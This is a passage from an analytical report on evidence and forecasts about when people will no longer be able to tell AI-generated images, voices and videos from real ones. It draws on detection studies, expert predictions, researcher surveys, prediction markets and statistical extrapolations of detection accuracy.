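Specialised detection programs are less suitable for comparisons across years. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best method averaged 75.0% and the worst 37.5%. Results varied widely between collections of images and depended heavily on how closely a program's training data resembled the test images. A fixed program could therefore do worse on new images because they are unfamiliar, even if people find them no harder to judge than older ones.

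Müller and Choong found such a mismatch for speech. Listeners had the most trouble with clips from commercial voice services, but the detection program classified at least 90% of those clips correctly. The program was least accurate on speech from language models (83.7%) and diffusion models (84.7%). A study that used it to choose the most deceptive clips would have missed the ones that fooled people most.

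## Forecasts of when unaided detection will fail

Hardly anyone has repeated a detection test with the same items, so forecasts of when unaided detection will fail rest on expert opinion or on a few scores from different years. Forecasters also mean different things by "failure" and seldom define it.

### What counts as failure

Most people who predict that unaided detection will fail seem to mean that the average person will do no better than guessing. For some items, this happened years ago. Readers scored 49.9% on short texts from GPT-3 in 2021, and viewers scored 48.2% on StyleGAN2 faces in 2022. In October 2024, British listeners could barely tell ElevenLabs clones from people reading aloud. Yet the average person still scored 85% in the portrait test that ended in February 2026. The date of failure therefore depends on the medium, the subject, the generator and who takes the test. Older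 people did much worse on those portraits than younger ones.

A stricter standard counts detection as failed only when even the best observers have to guess. With text, the best readers may still succeed long after the average reader fails, because a majority vote of five frequent chatbot users was wrong about only one article in 300. With faces the gap may be short, because super-recognisers scored only 57.3%. To test this standard, researchers have to pick the best people with one test and measure them with another, because the top scorers in any short test include some lucky guessers. In the University of Waterloo's *Can you tell AI-generated people from real ones?*, the researcher Pocol says people may come to struggle "no matter how trained they will be", but gives no date.

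Judgements can also be too unreliable to act on while people still beat chance by a wide margin. Acting on a suspicion pays, on average, if

(hit rate / false alarm rate) × (odds that the item is generated) > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the portrait test, the first ratio was about 5.9. If one portrait in a hundred is generated, the odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the ratio gives 0.06. Acting on a suspicion is then justified only if a missed fake does at least 17 times as much harm as a false alarm. A bank manager who rings a caller back loses a minute if the call was genuine and may save $400,000 if it was not, so even a weak suspicion is worth acting on. An examiner who accuses an innocent student does serious harm, so the same suspicion is not enough to justify an accusation.

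Failure in this practical sense can also reverse if generated media become more common. If half of all portraits were generated, the same viewers' suspicions would be right 86% of the time instead of 6%. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, from October 2026, the forensic researcher Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. But his "fake" may cover more than AI-generated media, and Pew found signs of AI on only 10% of web pages.

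### What forensic researchers predicted

Hao Li, a computer scientist known for making convincing deepfakes, made two forecasts in September 2019. According to Neatorama's *Deepfake Pioneer* (2019), he told a conference at MIT that deepfakes would be virtually impossible to detect with the naked eye in two to three years. Two days later he told CNBC that ordinary people would be able to make "perfectly real" deepfakes in six to twelve months. TechSpot wrote at the time that most people could still spot the signs of a fake. Futurism's *Counting Down* noted that the shorter forecast put perfect deepfakes before the 2020 US presidential election, and quoted Li as saying "there will be no way to tell if it's real or not".

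Li's shorter forecast expired in September 2020 and his longer one two years later. In the experiment by Groh, Epstein and colleagues, paid participants who saw one video at a time were right 66% of the time on face swaps from 2019 and 2020. In 2023, viewers still identified 72% of fake Biden and Trump speeches with generated voices, and called only 14% of the real speeches fake. No experiment can rule out that someone had made a perfect clip by then, but Li's shorter forecast was about what ordinary people could make, and it was too early.

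Farid's forecast is less specific. Fox News' *Deepfake identity theft is at our doorstep* reports his view that deepfake images will be impossible to tell from real ones "in coming years", a prediction that no single year's results could contradict. By June 2026, he was describing the problem as a current one. *World's Top Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes* quotes a *New York Times* report that he had stopped trusting his own eyes in the previous six months. The Daily Wire quotes him as saying "It's over" and adds that generators now imitate shadows, plants and the paths of projectiles well enough to remove many of the clues that forensic experts used.

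Farid's remarks are the closest these forecasts come to evidence about the best observers, but they describe his confidence, which has been a weak guide to accuracy in other tests. He also says he mentally draws lines for shadows in every image he sees, so he is still looking for clues. A scored test of forensic examiners on recent images would be better evidence than any of these interviews. The *Times* also wrote that Farid's research had proven most people could no longer tell a photograph from a digital creation. That fairly describes his result on StyleGAN2 faces, but people later scored 85% on portraits from newer generators.

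Siwei Lyu, who runs a laboratory for detecting fakes at the University at Buffalo, made a similar claim about 2025, writing that generated media had become "indistinguishable from authentic recordings for ordinary people" (Lyu, 2026). Taken literally, this is too strong. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study were right about 62.5% of video clips in November 2025, and those in a study Runway published two months later were right about 57%. Lyu also makes a narrower claim, that realism is high enough to fool nonexperts in low-resolution video calls and on social media. The two experiments do not refute this, because they used clean clips and viewers who knew what to look for.

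Fortune (2025) published the same article in December 2025, with a forecast for 2026 under the heading "The future is real time". Lyu expects actors whose faces and voices "adapt instantly to a prompt", and scammers who use "responsive avatars rather than fixed videos". Anyone can check whether such products exist, but Lyu does not say how often they will fool people. The 2026 experiment by Shykula and colleagues cannot show how often either, because it used recorded five-second clips, whereas a person on a live call can ask the caller to stand up or turn around. Lyu concludes that the main defence will shift from human judgement to signed media and forensic software, including a tool from his own laboratory.

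### Milestones in surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has helped survey AI researchers several times about when machines will reach particular milestones. The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), collected answers from 352 researchers in May and June 2016. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

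One of the 32 milestones was a program that turns a written passage into a recording that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". Inverse reports the forecast as nine years, or about 2025. That was roughly right for ordinary listeners and simple material. In Lavan and colleagues' test of October 2024, listeners had a d' of only 0.10 when they compared clones with people reading sentences. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, which included unscripted speech, d' was 0.73. Neither study tested expert listeners or used professional actors, who do more than read a line clearly. The results therefore don't settle whether the milestone has been met as worded, though by 2025 the technology was at least near it.

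A second milestone was a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift". AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* (2017) summarises the 2016 answers as likely within ten years and quite likely within twenty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, with about 250 answering on each task. They gave the song at least a 50% chance by 2028, so seven years of progress had not brought the expected date much closer.

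These milestones are harder to check than they seem, because a task counts as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year, whether or not it chooses to. The song milestone, for example, could be met without anyone hearing such a song.

The dates also depend heavily on how the researchers ask. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and half gave the probability for a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34. Answers also change between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 expected dates moved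 earlier and 11 moved later. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents know AI but have no unusual skill at forecasting.

Only two of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, the recording and the song, depend on people failing to notice a difference. The surveys therefore give no date for photographs, video or conversation.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

On Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write and settle. *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* stood at 48% while still open, and its creator resolved it as "no". *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* also resolved as "no", in January 2026. The rules required clips of a single animal doing something harder than walking. As a rough standard, "fewer than 10% of casual, attentive viewers would suspect" such a clip if it appeared among real footage. The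 creator did not use a panel of viewers, but looked at some of the clips users submitted and found none that clearly met the rules, in several cases because the movement lasted less than five seconds.

In the same month, Runway reported that viewers were right only 45% to 47% of the time on its clips of animals and of architecture, which is no better than guessing. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Runway's clips started from a real first frame, and one careful judge looking for a stiff fin is harder to fool than the average of a thousand people. The 10% standard would also be almost impossible to meet with viewers who expect fakes. Runway's participants called 42% of real clips generated, so real footage of animals would have failed that standard too.

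The Manifold market *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030?* stood at 68% in 2026. It resolves as "yes" if its creator knows of no method, human or automatic, that keeps both misses and false alarms below 15% on short clips, a threshold equivalent to a d' of about 2.1. It could therefore resolve as "yes" while people still judge clips correctly 80% of the time, well above chance. Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study missed 47% of the new clips and wrongly flagged 24% of the real ones. People thus already fall far short of the standard, and the outcome now depends mainly on whether software can meet it.

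The probability of "yes" on Manifold's *Instant deepfakes of anyone (doing anything) by the end of 2027?* rose from 66% in an older copy of the page to 81%. A photograph counts if it is believable on casual inspection, even if forensic analysis would expose it, and the best of ten attempts is enough. But the generator must follow almost any description, place up to five chosen people in one picture, and be open to the public for $100 or less. One trader thought the technology was at least 95% of the way there and blamed company restrictions for the rest. The market could therefore resolve "no" just because companies had refused to sell such a product.

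Questions on Metaculus, where users submit probabilities instead of bets, are even less directly related to detection accuracy. In Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), 211 forecasters gave a 75% chance that such an attempt would reach the front page of a major news source, and one did. In Metaculus' *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, 81 forecasters gave a 20% chance that a deepfake of a candidate in the 2018 elections would get two million views, and none did. Both forecasts leaned the right way, but the damage a deepfake does and the views it gets don't show how hard it is to detect.

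### Extrapolating from falling scores

Another way to forecast is to extend a decline in scores. *Authentication Collapse*, a wiki page last edited in December 2025, gives 2028 as the time frame for a collapse in people's and programs' ability to authenticate media. A January 2026 version, Longterm Wiki's *Authentication Collapse*, gives 2025 to 2028, and its summary says that human detection "has fallen to 24.5% for video and 55% overall". Those two figures don't show a decline, which would require an earlier score on a comparable test. The 55% is close to the average accuracy that Diel and colleagues calculated from many studies, and the 24.5% is close to the 24% that viewers scored in one experiment on high-quality deepfakes. The summary also doesn't give a score that would count as a collapse, so 2028 could pass without showing whether the forecast was right.

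Epoch AI's two figures, 71% for early Midjourney images and 54% for images from models released since 2025, are a better basis for a forecast because they come from one survey. If we treat these hit rates as the accuracy of unbiased viewers on a balanced test, and assume the two sets of images are three years apart, accuracy fell by 17 points, or 5.7 points a year. At that rate, it would fall the remaining four points to 50% in about eight and a half months. If the 54% had a margin of error of three points, the estimate would range from two months to a year and a half.

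The same line reaches 37% accuracy three years after the second score. People would then be misjudging most pictures, which greater realism cannot cause, so accuracy cannot follow a straight line for long.

It makes more sense to extrapolate d', which is zero when real and generated pictures look alike. For an unbiased viewer, accuracy is the share of the bell curve to the left of d'/2, so 71% corresponds to a d' of 1.11 and 54% to 0.20. If d' shrinks by a constant proportion, it keeps 18% of its value over three years, or about 57% each year:

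d' after t years = 0.20 × 0.57^t

On this curve, the margin above 50% never reaches zero. Accuracy would be 52.3% after one year, 51.3% after two, and about 51% after two and a half. A third curve, which levels off at 53%, also passes through both scores. Two scores aren't enough to show which of the three curves is right, so the predicted date depends on which one the forecaster chooses.

The assumption about bias matters even more. The table repeats the calculation with the hit rates that Das reports and two possible false alarm rates, each applied to both old and new images. The last column shows when an unbiased viewer with the resulting d' would be right 51% of the time.

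| False alarm rate | d', early Midjourney | d', models since 2025 | If d' falls in a straight line, zero after | If d' shrinks by a constant proportion, 51% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased viewers (29%, then 46%) | 1.11 | 0.20 | 8 months | 2.4 years |
| 35% | 0.94 | 0.49 | 3.2 years | 10 years |
| 14% | 1.63 | 1.18 | 7.8 years | 29 years |

The same two hit rates are therefore consistent both with unaided detection failing in eight months and with people still doing slightly better than chance in the 2050s.

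### Whether any date is worth naming

The main reason to expect failure comes from comparisons in which the same viewers judged old and new items. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, for example, viewers were worse at telling fake from real with clips from new generators than with two older collections of video. This is good evidence that detection is getting worse, but weak evidence of how fast, because the older collections consisted mostly of face swaps and animated faces, while the newer clips were generated from start to finish. Viewers already can't tell some material from real video, such as the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame.

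One commenter on Manifold's question about indistinguishable deepfakes argues that most investment goes into fooling people, because fooling software is useful only for fraud and cyberwarfare. But companies mainly sell pictures that customers like, and those can be easy to recognise as AI-generated, as Grok Imagine's popular clips were. People who want to deceive can partly compensate by generating many versions and keeping the best, as Pavão did with Midjourney.

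One objection to a single date is that older generators sometimes fool people more than newer ones. PetaPixel reports that people taking Microsoft's quiz recognised 45% of the images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), compared with 63% of all generated images. If half of the pictures were generated, the false alarm rate was about 39%, which gives a d' of roughly 0.15 for GANs and 0.6 for generated images in general. Roca and colleagues attribute the look of a picture more to a model's training data than to its design. They also cite a 2023 experiment with a failure rate similar to theirs, so scores on mixed sets had not clearly fallen since then. The GANs had an easier job, making single faces and small repairs to real photographs, so people reached chance on that job first, and these results don't mean that generators are getting worse.

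Training could also delay failure. The intelligence analysts' d' rose by 0.36 after half an hour of instruction. If viewers of the newest images gained as much, their d' would rise from 0.20 to 0.56, the constant-proportion curve's value about 1.8 years earlier. But nobody has shown that such lessons carry over to newer generators, and a course that delays failure by less than two years would need regular updates.

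Growing doubt about real media can also make a forecast too optimistic. On r/RealOrAI, the estimated hit rate rose from 66% to 89% in eleven months, but d' fell slightly, and the forum came to call about half of all real posts AI. A straight line through the two hit rates reaches 100% about five months later, which would wrongly suggest that people were about to catch every fake. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), an experiment with 100 people, suggests one way such doubt spreads. Participants first watched either AI-generated or human-made videos, and then both groups watched human-made ones. According to the paper's subtitle, realistic AI videos "disrupt confidence in authentic videos". People's judgements could therefore become useless because they reject too much that is real, even while their hit rate is rising.
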